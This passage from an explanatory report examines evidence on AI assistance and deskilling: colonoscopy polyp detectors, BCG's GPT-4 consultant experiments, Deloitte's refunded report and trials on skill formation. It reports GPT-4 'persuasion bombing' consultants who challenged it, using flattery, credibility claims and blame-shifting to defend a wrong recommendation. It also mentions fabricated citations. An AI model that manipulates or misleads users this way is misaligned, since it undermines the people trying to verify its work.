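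A Japanese study comes closer to the Polish arrangement, because its doctors alternated between rooms with AI and rooms without. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one hospital for three years and compared 2,356 examinations that used AI with 2,356 similar ones that didn't. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25 per cent improved, and the rest did not change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial in the journal *Endoscopy*, called this reassuring but noted that the research team included developers of the AI system. It also stated that the Polish fall was greatest among less experienced doctors, which can't be right, since all 19 doctors in the Polish study were veterans. Doctors can improve for other reasons over three years, so the Japanese study cannot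 show that AI caused the improvement.

Two British doctors, Henry and East (2026), pointed out in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that doctors in the Japanese study had found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer in the rooms without AI. They suggested that the system draws attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team gave cancer rates of 1.8 per cent without AI and 0.7 per cent with it. They argued that the numbers were small, and that doctors would hardly need help to see cancers averaging 20 millimetres across. They thought it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in ways the matching had missed. The reply also gives counts of 31 and 16 cancers. If each count is out of 2,356 patients, the first rate is 1.3 per cent instead of 1.8, so the gap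 may be smaller than reported.

Some evidence suggests that AI can also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared endoscopists who had trained with AI to those who had trained without it. Once they were working independently, the AI-trained doctors had a detection rate 5.3 percentage points higher. The study covered 6,000 patients but only six doctors, so one or two naturally careful doctors could have produced the difference. The AI-trained doctors also took 0.8 minutes longer to withdraw the tube.

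### When patients are better off

A clinic that uses AI for some examinations detects polyps more often in those, but may detect them less often in the rest. Suppose doctors' detection rate was *b* before the clinic introduced AI, and afterwards is *a* with AI and *u* without it. If the clinic uses AI for a share *q* of examinations, its average detection rate is *qa* + (1 − *q*)*u*, which is higher than *b* when *q* is greater than (*b* − *u*) / (*a* − *u*).

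Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points. They suspect that this figure overstates the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison groups may have been searching less well than they did before they had AI. The table shows how much this matters if we take the Polish fall at face value.

| Assumption | Before AI | AI on | AI off | Share of examinations that must use AI |
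|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI adds 8.1 points to the old rate | 28.4% | 36.5% | 22.4% | More than 43% |
| AI adds 8.1 points to the new, lower rate | 28.4% | 30.5% | 22.4% | More than 74% |
| AI adds only what it did in Poland | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | No share is enough |

In either of the first two cases, patients at a clinic that always uses AI are better off than before the clinic adopted it. Doctors' weaker searching without AI matters only when the system breaks down or a doctor moves to a hospital that doesn't have one. But a clinic that uses AI on half its days could leave its patients worse off than before it adopted AI.

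Detection rates are only an indirect measure of what matters to patients. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas (those most likely to become cancer) found per examination did not change after AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been missing mainly less dangerous growths. The extra growths that doctors find with AI are also mostly tiny. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial at hospitals that already had high detection rates, AI increased the number of adenomas found per examination, but doctors found about as many advanced ones without it. AI can also lead to unnecessary treatment. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review, reports a 39 per cent increase in removals of hyperplastic polyps, which are mostly harmless. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal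 Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy reduces cancers or deaths.

### What doctors fear, and what they still need

Doctors are more worried about losing skills than this evidence alone would justify. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. In a 2026 survey of 355 clinicians for Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, 77 per cent of doctors and 70 per cent of nurses were concerned about deskilling. Wolters Kluwer sells reference software to hospitals.

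In an American Medical Association survey, 88 per cent of physicians had some concern about skill loss, Fierce Healthcare reports in *AMA: Physicians' use of AI doubled from 2023 to 2026*. Seventy per cent worried about current students and trainees, but only 28 per cent worried about themselves. They may be right that beginners are at greater risk. But the airline pilots whose hand-flying had slipped below standard also believed they were still highly skilled, so a doctor's confidence is weak evidence of how well that doctor would do without AI.

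Some skills will stop mattering. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Chehade, a surgeon who used to worry that young colleagues trained on keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. Spotting polyps unaided could also stop mattering, but AI would first have to become reliable on the growths it now handles poorly. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov warn that AI has had little effect on how well doctors detect serrated polyps, another kind that can lead to cancer. They add that current systems do not warn a doctor who is withdrawing the tube too fast or leaving part of the bowel unseen.

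They recommend regular sessions without AI for trainees, and van de Sande and colleagues recommend them for practising doctors as well. Nobody has shown that such sessions work, and the Polish doctors' rate fell even though they had days without AI every week or so. "There is no established solution against deskilling right now," said Mori, a co-author of both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), a news article that Scientific American reprinted. A clinic can at least check whether it has the problem by recording whether the AI was on during each examination and tracking detection rates with and without it.

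## Management consultants solving a business case with GPT-4

The Polish doctors were not given the polyp detector at random, so other changes that winter could explain why they found fewer adenomas. Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a large management consulting firm, avoided this problem in 2023 by running a randomised experiment on its own staff. It tested GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, which could take over much more of the work than the polyp detector could. GPT-4 could read a client's figures, choose between the options and write the memo recommending one.

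*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, published in *Organization Science* in 2026, reports the results. The paper also introduced the term "jagged frontier". A single project can include tasks on both sides of the frontier, and a new model can change where the frontier lies.

### The experiment

BCG's chief executive invited the firm's consultants by email. Of the 852 who replied, 758 took part. They were early in their careers and made up about 7 per cent of the consultants at their level. The researchers had 385 of them develop an idea for a new shoe and the other 373 advise a fictional clothing company.

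Everyone first did a similar task without AI, which gave the researchers a baseline score. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. One group worked without AI, another had GPT-4, and the third had GPT-4 and an overview, in videos and documents, of how to write prompts that get better answers. As an incentive, honest effort earned the consultants recognition that counted towards their annual bonus. The bottom 5 per cent lost this recognition, and supervisors were told about the top 20 per cent.

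Nobody tested the consultants without GPT-4 afterwards, so the experiment can show whether people accept wrong answers, but not whether they lose skills.

### Eighteen tasks that suited GPT-4

The shoe group had 90 minutes to complete as many of 18 tasks as they could. They thought of at least ten shoes for a neglected market or sport, chose the best one, divided the footwear market into segments, wrote slogans and a press release, and finally outlined a magazine article. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 gave useful answers to simple prompts on this kind of work.

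| Shoe tasks | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Quality, out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |

On average, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more tasks and worked 25.1 per cent faster, and graders rated their answers about 32 per cent higher.

The result hardly changed when the researchers allowed for mistakes in spelling and grammar, so the graders, who were business students, were probably not just rewarding tidy prose. Design students with experience in footwear then graded the answers again and found slightly larger gains, of 36 to 39 per cent. Design students also rated each idea from the first task separately for creativity, and the gain was only 12 to 14 per cent. GPT-4 may have helped more with developing and presenting ideas than with coming up with them.

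Consultants who scored lower on the baseline task gained the most from GPT-4. Part of this difference probably reflects bad luck on that task, because baseline scores only weakly predicted later quality. Each additional baseline point was associated with 0.17 more points on the shoe tasks.

None of these tasks had a single right answer, and nobody made or sold the shoes. A client who asks for ten ideas loses little if a few are bad, because someone will choose among them, but can lose much more from a bad recommendation about where to invest.

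### The case built to defeat GPT-4

The other 373 consultants wrote to the chief executive of Kleding, a fictional company with three clothing brands, one each for men, women and children. He wanted to know which brand to invest in to increase revenue. The consultants had a spreadsheet of each brand's finances and notes from interviews with company insiders. They had up to an hour to write 500 to 750 words.

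The researchers and BCG adapted the case from those the firm uses in job interviews, and tested versions of it to make sure that GPT-4 couldn't solve it. The spreadsheet looked complete, but remarks in the accompanying interviews changed what its figures meant. Someone who simply pasted everything into GPT-4 would get the wrong recommendation. The consultant advising the chain of shoe shops could be misled in a similar way if the accounts showed two years of falling sales on the high street, but the shop's manager mentioned halfway through a long interview that roadworks had closed the street for most of that time.

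| Kleding case | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Chose the right brand | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |
| Coherence of all memos, out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Coherence of right memos | 5.95 | about 6.7 | about 7.4 |
| Coherence of wrong memos | 5.33 | about 7.1 | about 6.8 |

Of all the consultants with GPT-4, 65 per cent chose the right brand, compared with 84 per cent of those without AI. Those with GPT-4 used only about half of the hour on average, so they weren't short of time.

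This looks like automation bias. The consultants had the interviews that contradicted GPT-4's answer, and their colleagues without AI usually drew the right conclusion from them. But 65 per cent of those with GPT-4 also got the right answer. If the model nearly always recommended the wrong brand, most of them must have corrected it or worked out the answer themselves.

The overview of prompting showed no sign of protecting people. The group that received it did 11 points worse than the group with GPT-4 alone, although a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in twelve. Perhaps learning to get more out of the tool made people more willing to trust it, but the experiment can't show whether that was the reason.

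Consultants who had been at BCG for a year or less were about 12 percentage points less likely to choose the right brand than those who had been there longer. This figure covers both consultants who used AI and those who didn't, so it doesn't show that experience protects people against a chatbot's errors in particular.

The 19-point drop comes from a single case, which the researchers designed to be hard for GPT-4, so it isn't the typical effect of using AI for analysis. It shows what can happen when a task is beyond the model's abilities, but not how often consultants face such tasks.

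### Wrong memos that read well

Business students and BCG consultants from outside the experiment rated how coherent and persuasive each memo was. Nobody told them which brand was right. Memos written with GPT-4 scored higher whether or not they recommended the right brand.

In the last two rows of the table, the figures for the AI groups are the average score without GPT-4 plus its estimated effect. The estimates for wrong memos are rough because there were only 105 in all. Even so, wrong memos written with GPT-4 scored higher (about 7) than right memos written without AI (5.95).

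A manager at a consulting firm may have to judge a memo without having read the interviews behind it, as these graders did. Without AI, muddled writing was a weak sign of muddled analysis, as right memos scored only 0.6 points higher than wrong ones. In the group with GPT-4 alone, wrong memos scored at least as well as right ones. In the overview group, right memos still scored about 0.7 points higher, so the quality of the writing remained some guide to the quality of the analysis.

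A manager who receives some memos written with AI and some without might check only the most clumsily written ones. Many of those would come from people who worked without AI and were usually right.

The manager has to go back to the evidence instead. For Kleding, this means reading the interviews and looking for a remark that would overturn the recommendation. The manager would then be doing much of the work the consultant may have skipped, which could easily take longer than the 7 to 11 minutes GPT-4 saved on each memo.

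### Cyborgs, centaurs and self-automators

*Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, analyses nearly 5,000 exchanges between 244 consultants and GPT-4. These are almost certainly the consultants who had GPT-4 in the Kleding case, since that group also numbered 244 and had to recommend one of three brands. The researchers grouped the consultants by three styles of working.

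| Style | Share | Who chose what to do | Who chose how to do it | Accuracy | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborgs | 60% | Consultant | Largely GPT-4 | Below centaurs | High |
| Centaurs | 14% | Consultant | Consultant | Highest | High |
| Self-automators | 27% | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Below centaurs | Lower |

Cyborgs conversed with GPT-4 throughout the work. They broke the case into steps, gave the model roles to play, pointed out contradictions and asked it to check its answers. Prompting guides recommend roughly this approach, yet cyborgs were less accurate than centaurs. Some asked GPT-4 to check a wrong answer and then accepted the confident justification it produced.

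Centaurs used the model for a few specific jobs. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, gives the example of a consultant who asked it how to calculate an industry's growth rate from 2013 to 2017 and then did the sum in Excel. The yearly growth rate is (*b*/*a*)^(1/4) − 1, where *a* is the size of the market in 2013 and *b* its size in 2017. The consultant relied on the model only for the formula, and still had to choose the figures and decide what the result meant for the client.

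Self-automators put the whole case into one or two prompts. Forty-four per cent of them accepted the reply without changing a word, and the rest made only superficial edits. About one in eight of all the consultants using GPT-4 handed in its text unchanged, although they knew researchers were studying their work. In *3 ways to use AI*, Walsh quotes Lifshitz, a co-author, who thinks such copying and pasting is much more common in many offices.

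All three styles would satisfy a company rule that a human must stay "in the loop", meaning that a person must take part in the work before anyone uses the result. A manager who looks only at the final text may not be able to tell the styles apart. A cyborg who spends half an hour improving an answer before accepting it can leave the same record as a self-automator who accepts the first reply.

It is too early to conclude that everyone should work like a centaur, because the consultants chose their own styles. The better ones may have preferred to do their own analysis. Someone who spotted the decisive remark in the interviews early on also had little reason to ask GPT-4 which brand to choose, and would look like a centaur in the logs because they already knew the answer.

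There were also only about 34 centaurs, so if three-quarters of them chose the right brand, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way. Candelon and colleagues rank the styles without giving accuracy figures, and a style could rank first with a modest score, since only 65 per cent of all the people with GPT-4 were right. It would be more useful to know whether centaurs did better than the consultants without AI, 84 per cent of whom were right.

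Candelon and colleagues write that the consultants were not given different instructions on how to work with the model. But if these are the consultants from the Kleding case, about half had received the prompting overview, which could have encouraged them to work as cyborgs. Researchers could test whether the centaur style itself helps by randomly assigning some consultants to reach their own answer before opening the chatbot.

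### Claims about what people learnt

The researchers also argue that each style affected the consultants' skills. In their account, centaurs deepened their knowledge of business problems, cyborgs kept their existing knowledge and learnt how to work with AI, and self-automators gained nothing.

The researchers inferred these effects from the recorded exchanges and follow-up interviews. They did not give people a second case to solve without GPT-4, and the baseline task came before the case, so it could not show what anyone had learnt from it. A centaur who looks up the growth formula may or may not remember it next month. Half an hour on one case is also very little time to gain or lose expertise.

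The claim about self-automators is the most plausible, since people rarely learn to analyse a case by copying out the answer. But these consultants missed only one exercise. They would fail to acquire the skill if they worked this way for years, and nobody has yet followed them for that long.

Lifshitz told Walsh that companies can reasonably automate repetitive, menial work where the risk is low. This is sensible advice, but companies can find it hard to know beforehand which work is low-risk. The Finnish accountants' depreciation calculations were repetitive too, and their firm didn't discover how much depended on understanding them until it had withdrawn the software.

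### Arguing with GPT-4

Some consultants did question GPT-4's recommendation, and Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* reports on 72 of them. The researchers classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies to their 4,339 prompts. When consultants asked for a justification or objected, GPT-4 often defended its first answer more intensely, which the researchers call persuasion bombing.

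The replies escalated in three stages. At first, GPT-4 gave more statistics to support its original recommendation. If the consultant persisted, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but kept the same conclusion. After further objections, it combined claims about its own credibility, more arguments and friendlier language. According to the summary of MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, GPT-4 also sent large amounts of unrequested data and analysis.

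Some of GPT-4's replies included a concession, such as "You are correct in your assessment", but then supported the original recommendation. Another included an apology for the confusion and the statement "it seems you did not provide any financial data", which shifted the blame to the consultant.

GPT-4's reply to a challenge can mislead someone who is used to checking work with colleagues. If a junior analyst responds with three new tables, they have probably gone back to the figures, and may have found the mistake if there was one. GPT-4 could produce three tables in seconds for whichever brand it had recommended. Its reply is evidence for the recommendation only if it would have replied differently had the recommendation been wrong.

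A consultant learns little from asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" if it always repeats its answer or always changes it.

The number of people involved is unclear. Stackpole (2026) puts it at 244 in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*. Most likely, 244 consultants had GPT-4 and 72 of them tried to check its answers in the chat. If so, fewer than a third challenged the model directly, although others may have checked its work against the spreadsheet.

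The researchers only observed the conversations, so their analysis also can't show how many more consultants would have chosen the right brand if GPT-4 had backed down. An honest adviser with the right answer would also respond to a challenge with figures and reasons, and the same scheme would count some of this as persuasion. The tactics are worrying here because the recommendation was wrong. Lifshitz blames the model's design, which she thinks favours adoption and repeated use. She may be right, but the conversations show only what GPT-4 wrote, not what in its training caused it.

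Downes (2026), a writer on education and technology, objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the case may not have a correct answer. He adds that students might also reasonably defend their own analysis against a professor's. The objection about GPT-4's age is fair. The objection about the correct answer is weaker, because 84 per cent of the consultants who worked without AI chose the brand the designers had in mind, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. They may all have shared the assumptions of their profession, but they clearly found the same thing in the evidence.

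The researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat and to ask for neutral, academic replies. They also advise companies to use separate AI systems to criticise the first one's output. Checking outside the chat is the safest option, because the spreadsheet and interviews stay the same when someone challenges an answer. A second AI system could help, but if it misses the same interview remark as the first, a favourable review from it will make the mistake look more credible.

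Companies can also build a pause into the review of AI-generated text. In an experiment described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, adding some friction to this review improved accuracy without adding much time to the task. But friction can only help with errors that people can recognise once they stop to look.

### What depended on GPT-4

GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, and a current one might well solve the Kleding case. The fall from 84 to 65 per cent happened because GPT-4 did not combine the interviews and the figures correctly, so it would not occur with a model that did. The gains on the shoe tasks would probably be larger today, since they depended on the model's abilities.

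How a chatbot responds to objections depends on its training, so persuasion bombing may have become more or less common in later models. Those models can argue well for a wrong answer. In one online quiz, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better at talking people into both right and wrong answers than humans who had an incentive to persuade them. But its influence weakened over repeated encounters, and the experimenters had told it to persuade, so the quiz doesn't show how a model behaves when a user is trying to check its work.

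The findings about people are likely to last longer. Consultants who had the evidence, enough time and a reason to do well still accepted a wrong answer, and more than a quarter of those with GPT-4 handed over the whole case. Consultants using a better model will see fewer wrong answers, but they may also have less reason to check for them.

A rough calculation shows how these effects might balance. Suppose consultants get 84 per cent of cases right without AI. With AI, they get 95 per cent right when its answer is right and 65 per cent when its answer is wrong. The 84 and 65 come from the Kleding case, and the 95 is invented. With these figures, AI improves the consultants' average if it is wrong in fewer than about 37 per cent of cases, because (95 − 84) / (95 − 65) is about 0.37.

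If the model is wrong only 10 per cent of the time, the consultants' average rises to 92 per cent. If they then check less because the model is so reliable, and catch only a fifth of its errors, their average is still 87.5 per cent, better than working without AI. But nearly two-thirds of their remaining mistakes are AI errors that they missed. The firm is right to use the model, but its managers have more reason than before to look specifically for those errors.

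BCG's later experiment mostly concerned a different question, how consultants perform when they use AI for data science they had not trained in. To repeat the Kleding test with a current model, researchers would need a case the model gets wrong and most consultants get right. Such cases are becoming harder to find, at least among problems a person can solve in an hour.

### A refund in Australia

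In October 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of the A$440,000 that the Australian government had paid it to review a computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The employment department had published Deloitte's report earlier that year. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited research that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In a corrected version, Deloitte removed the false references and disclosed that it had used a tool based on GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

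False references are typical of AI-generated text, although Deloitte did not publicly blame the tool for them. It is also unclear which other parts of the work the team gave to the tool, or how carefully anyone checked the draft. One incident can't show how often this happens, since reports attract attention only when an outsider finds the errors.

These errors should have been among the easiest to find, since anyone can look up a book or a court judgment, yet neither the firm nor its client caught the false references. In the Kleding case, checking the references would not have exposed the mistake, because a memo could recommend the wrong brand while citing only real figures and interviews. Rudge became suspicious without needing to check every footnote, because one of the invented books was attributed to a law professor at his own university and he knew enough about her field to doubt that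 she had written it.

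## Consultants and programmers doing technical work that is new to them

Rudge could doubt the invented book because he knew something about its subject. Many people now use AI for work they know little about, and OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) reports that they come to use it regularly for some of these tasks. A consultant who has never written a program can ask ChatGPT for one and hand in the result. Two randomised trials, one with consultants and one with programmers, tested whether people who use AI to do new work also learn to do it. Both trials took the AI away afterwards, unlike BCG's experiment on the jagged frontier.

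### Consultants doing data science

In spring 2024 BCG ran another trial on its own consultants, with researchers from Boston University and OpenAI. *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in October 2026. The working paper on the trial, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton* by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, gives the detailed figures.

The researchers randomly split 986 consultants into two equal groups. One group trained for 15 to 20 minutes in writing prompts for technical problems, then used ChatGPT with GPT-4. The other group learnt to use Google and programmers' question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow, and worked without ChatGPT. More than 60 per cent of the consultants had never written code or knew only the basics.

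Each person got two of three tasks, chosen at random, with up to 90 minutes for each. The coding task was to clean and combine two data files with a Python program, and then find the five customers with the highest average cost. In the statistics task, people looked for faults in an analysis plan of the sort ChatGPT might suggest, and interpreted charts. The prediction task was to work out from past results how predictable international football matches were. The researchers designed all three tasks so that GPT-4 would get them wrong without human help.

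BCG also had 44 of its data scientists do the tasks without AI. The figures in the table are percentage points above or below the data scientists' standard.

| Task | Web resources only | ChatGPT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | −63 | −14 | 49 |
| Statistics | −32 | −12 | 20 |
| Prediction | −43 | −26 | 17 |

The paper's summary gives the last gain as 18 points. Consultants with ChatGPT also finished the coding task about 9 minutes sooner and the prediction task about 14 minutes sooner. About half of those assigned (487 people) completed both their tasks, but similar numbers dropped out of each group. The coding gain is still at least 47 points after allowing for the small difference in drop-out.

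Wiles and colleagues are generous in concluding that consultants with ChatGPT coded as well as the data scientists. The consultants scored 14 points lower, with a margin of error from about 30 points lower to 2 points higher. The researchers had planned to score the final answer, but so few people reached it in the time that they counted correct steps towards it instead. Of the 167 consultants with ChatGPT who submitted the coding task, only five named the right five customers, and nobody without ChatGPT did. The other 97 per cent of the consultants using ChatGPT submitted a list that was wrong or unfinished.

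### Five questions without ChatGPT

After the tasks, everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT. One was about the probability of getting three heads in three coin tosses, another was about selecting rows of data in Python, and the other three were about machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data. The groups' results differed by less than 3 percentage points on three of the five questions. Of the remaining two, the ChatGPT group did about 5 points better on one and 7.5 points worse on the other, but chance could explain both differences.

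Candelon, Krayer and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI as an ‘exoskeleton’*, compare generative AI to a wearable frame that lets people lift more than they could unaided. Someone who takes off the frame is no stronger than before. BCG (2024) likewise concluded that the consultants could do new kinds of work with the tool but had not learned the skills themselves.

The trial gives little sign that doing the tasks without ChatGPT improved people's skills, though the comparison suggests it would have. The consultants answered no similar technical questions beforehand, but their tasks were assigned at random, so people who had done a task can be compared with people who had not. In the group without ChatGPT, doing the coding task made no detectable difference to answers on the coding question. The same was true of the statistics question and two of the three machine learning questions.

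The remaining question, about a type of prediction problem, is the exception.

| Correct answers to one question about prediction | Had done the prediction task | Had not done it |
|---|---|---|
| Web resources only | 83% | 68% |
| ChatGPT | 68% | 74% |

These figures, calculated from the paper's regression results, are what one would expect if people learnt from building a model themselves but not from building one with ChatGPT. However, on another machine-learning question it was the ChatGPT group that seemed to have learnt from the task. With five questions and several comparisons for each, one such pattern could easily arise by chance.

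The test also could not measure learning precisely. Ninety-one per cent of the people without ChatGPT got the coin question right, which left little room for improvement. Three hours is also a short time to learn data science. The instructions for the statistics task, reproduced in Wiles, Krayer and colleagues' *Online Appendix for Generative AI as a Temporary Exoskeleton*, promised recognition to people whose answers ranked in the top half and did not mention a later test. The consultants therefore had good reason to finish the task but little reason to study it. The trial shows that people can do far better work without learning anything measurable, but it does not show that ChatGPT stopped them from learning.

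### Misjudging what GPT-4 could do

A few hours with ChatGPT did not teach people where it fails, although the researchers had hoped it would. They asked everyone how likely GPT-4 was to solve each of seven problems. It could not solve four of them, such as choosing the best move in noughts and crosses or splitting a bill between people who had ordered different things. The group without ChatGPT put GPT-4's chances on those four at 65 to 75 per cent, and the ChatGPT group put them 5 to 10 percentage points higher.

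The ChatGPT group was also 6 points more confident about one of the problems GPT-4 could solve, so people seem to have become more optimistic about GPT-4 in general. This is understandable, because they had just spent hours on tasks where it helped them a great deal. Most of the seven problems had nothing to do with data science, and the consultants who had been most overconfident before the trial gained only slightly less from ChatGPT than the others. Still, people working outside their own field have to rely mostly on their experience with the tool when they decide whether to trust an answer, and here that experience made their estimates of what it could do less accurate.

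### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested people on something much closer to their own work. The 52 software engineers in the study used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. Anthropic, the AI company where Shen and Tamkin did the study, describes the engineers as mostly junior, although more than half reported at least seven years of coding experience.

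The engineers had up to 35 minutes for two short exercises. They had to write a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran, then write code to fetch records and handle any that were missing. Half of the engineers had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete and correct code for both exercises. The rest worked by hand from the same instructions and examples. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI. The researchers had told the engineers about the quiz beforehand, but had also encouraged them to work as fast as they could.

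The engineers who used AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, against 67 per cent for those who worked by hand. The paper itself gives a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. With only 26 people in each group, the margin of error runs from about 4 to 27 percentage points, so there was probably a loss, but its size is uncertain. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be chance. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second exercise, while everyone with AI completed both.

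The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code and narrowest on questions about what a piece of code does. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the engineers without AI ran into more errors during the exercises and had to fix them. That makes sense, since many of those errors involved the ideas tested in the quiz. But the researchers had not planned this breakdown, and it is based on only a few questions.

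Shen and Tamkin struggled to find a comparison group that would work without AI. In their first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people assigned to work without it used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the second, even after an explicit warning. They had to move to another recruitment platform, where they could check recordings of people's screens. A firm that asks its trainees to practise without AI may have the same problem.

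### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 engineers with AI into six patterns.

| What the engineers did | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code from the AI, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
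| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had the AI find or check errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The people in the first and fourth rows started in almost the same way, by having the AI write the code, but one group then asked a few questions. Those who kept asking the AI to fix their errors were the slowest and learnt the least.

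The engineers chose their own way of working, so the differences between the rows may reflect what they already knew. Someone who already understands this sort of programming can ask one question about a concept and write the rest, while someone who is lost will paste in one error message after another. Telling trainees to copy the top three rows is probably harmless, but the comparison doesn't show that it would help them. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a paper on how people practise, accepts the trial's overall result as causal but calls the comparison between patterns descriptive, and Anthropic makes no causal claim for it either.

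The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as the engineers who had no AI. But this compares the better half of one group with the whole of the other, and the better half of the engineers without AI must also have averaged above 67 per cent. The comparison therefore doesn't show that asking for explanations removes the harm. To test that, researchers would have to assign people at random to ask for explanations or for finished code.

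Goedecke's blog post, *How does AI impact skill formation?*, rightly questions some readers' assumption that the paper proves AI makes people slower and dumber. The AI group was no slower on average, and nobody lost an ability they had before. The AI group did learn less about one library, Trio, according to a test taken within minutes. Nobody tested them again a week later or watched them use Trio in a real project, where they might have caught up quickly.

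### When working unaided teaches people something

Both trials tested whether participants failed to acquire a new skill. Neither could have detected deskilling, because the participants did not have the skill to begin with. The programmers learnt more without AI than with it, while the consultants scored about the same on the final questions whether or not they had used ChatGPT.

One explanation is that nearly all the programmers could do the exercises without AI, and so learnt from doing them. The consultants without ChatGPT scored 63 points lower than the data scientists on the coding task, and people learn little from a task they can't do. If this is right, how much learning someone loses by using AI depends on how far they would have got without it.

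A larger trial fits this explanation only in part. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) gave 673 final-year German IT apprentices one task from their curriculum and two harder ones that went beyond it. They randomly assigned the apprentices to work either with ChatGPT or without any internet access. ChatGPT raised scores by 26 to 31 percentage points on the two harder tasks. After each task, the apprentices answered four questions about the material without AI. Those who had used ChatGPT understood it at least as well as the others, and on several tasks better. On the tasks that apprentices found hardest without AI, ChatGPT also made them more likely to submit a real answer instead of giving up, which would have taught them nothing. But the apprentices with AI also understood the curriculum task no less well, even though the others should have been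 able to learn by doing it themselves. The comparison group had no search engine or manual, so the trial may overstate the benefit of AI.

The results of other trials conflict too. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people. Access to an AI assistant raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations on a later, supervised test taken without AI, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who used the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who used it to write text lost their gains once they no longer had it. Here too, participants chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between them may explain this pattern.

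Two longer studies summarised by Brosch and colleagues suggest that people can learn from AI at work. Customer support agents who had been using an AI assistant kept some of their improvement when the system broke down. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, the junior lawyers improved most while using AI, but only the senior lawyers did better without it afterwards. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to see why a suggestion was good and could use the idea again, in which case less experienced people may learn less from AI even though it helps them more.

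### Programmers whose code AI writes

The assistants in the two main trials now look outdated. GPT-4 couldn't do the data science tasks alone, so the consultants had to take part. A current model could probably do all three tasks alone, so consultants using it would score much higher but might contribute almost nothing. Many programmers have also moved from asking a chatbot questions to directing agents that write and test whole programs.

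Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than the chat assistant in their trial did. Some of their engineers spent several minutes composing a single question, rereading the instructions and rewriting what they had typed, which probably taught them something. An agent requires little of that effort. The prediction is reasonable, but their trial could not test it, and the apprentices' results are a reason for caution.

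The limited evidence on agents is about how well people perform while using them. *Who the Agent Rewards*, a guide to this research, contrasts the assistants of 2023, which helped the least experienced workers most, with the agents of 2026, which give more help to people who understand the problem. It draws on a large Anthropic study of people using Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Studies of usage can't show that understanding causes the better results, because people who understand a problem differ from others in many ways. If it does, programmers who never learn the basics will get less out of the agent while using it, as well as being worse off without it.

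A researcher quoted by Scientific American (2026) warned that the next generations of programmers may not understand the foundations of coding well without hands-on experience. It isn't clear which foundations they will need. Shen and Tamkin left writing code out of their quiz, partly because syntax errors are easy to correct with an AI query or a web search. They tested the skills people need to supervise AI-written code, and of these, the ability to find errors suffered most.

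### When a borrowed skill is enough

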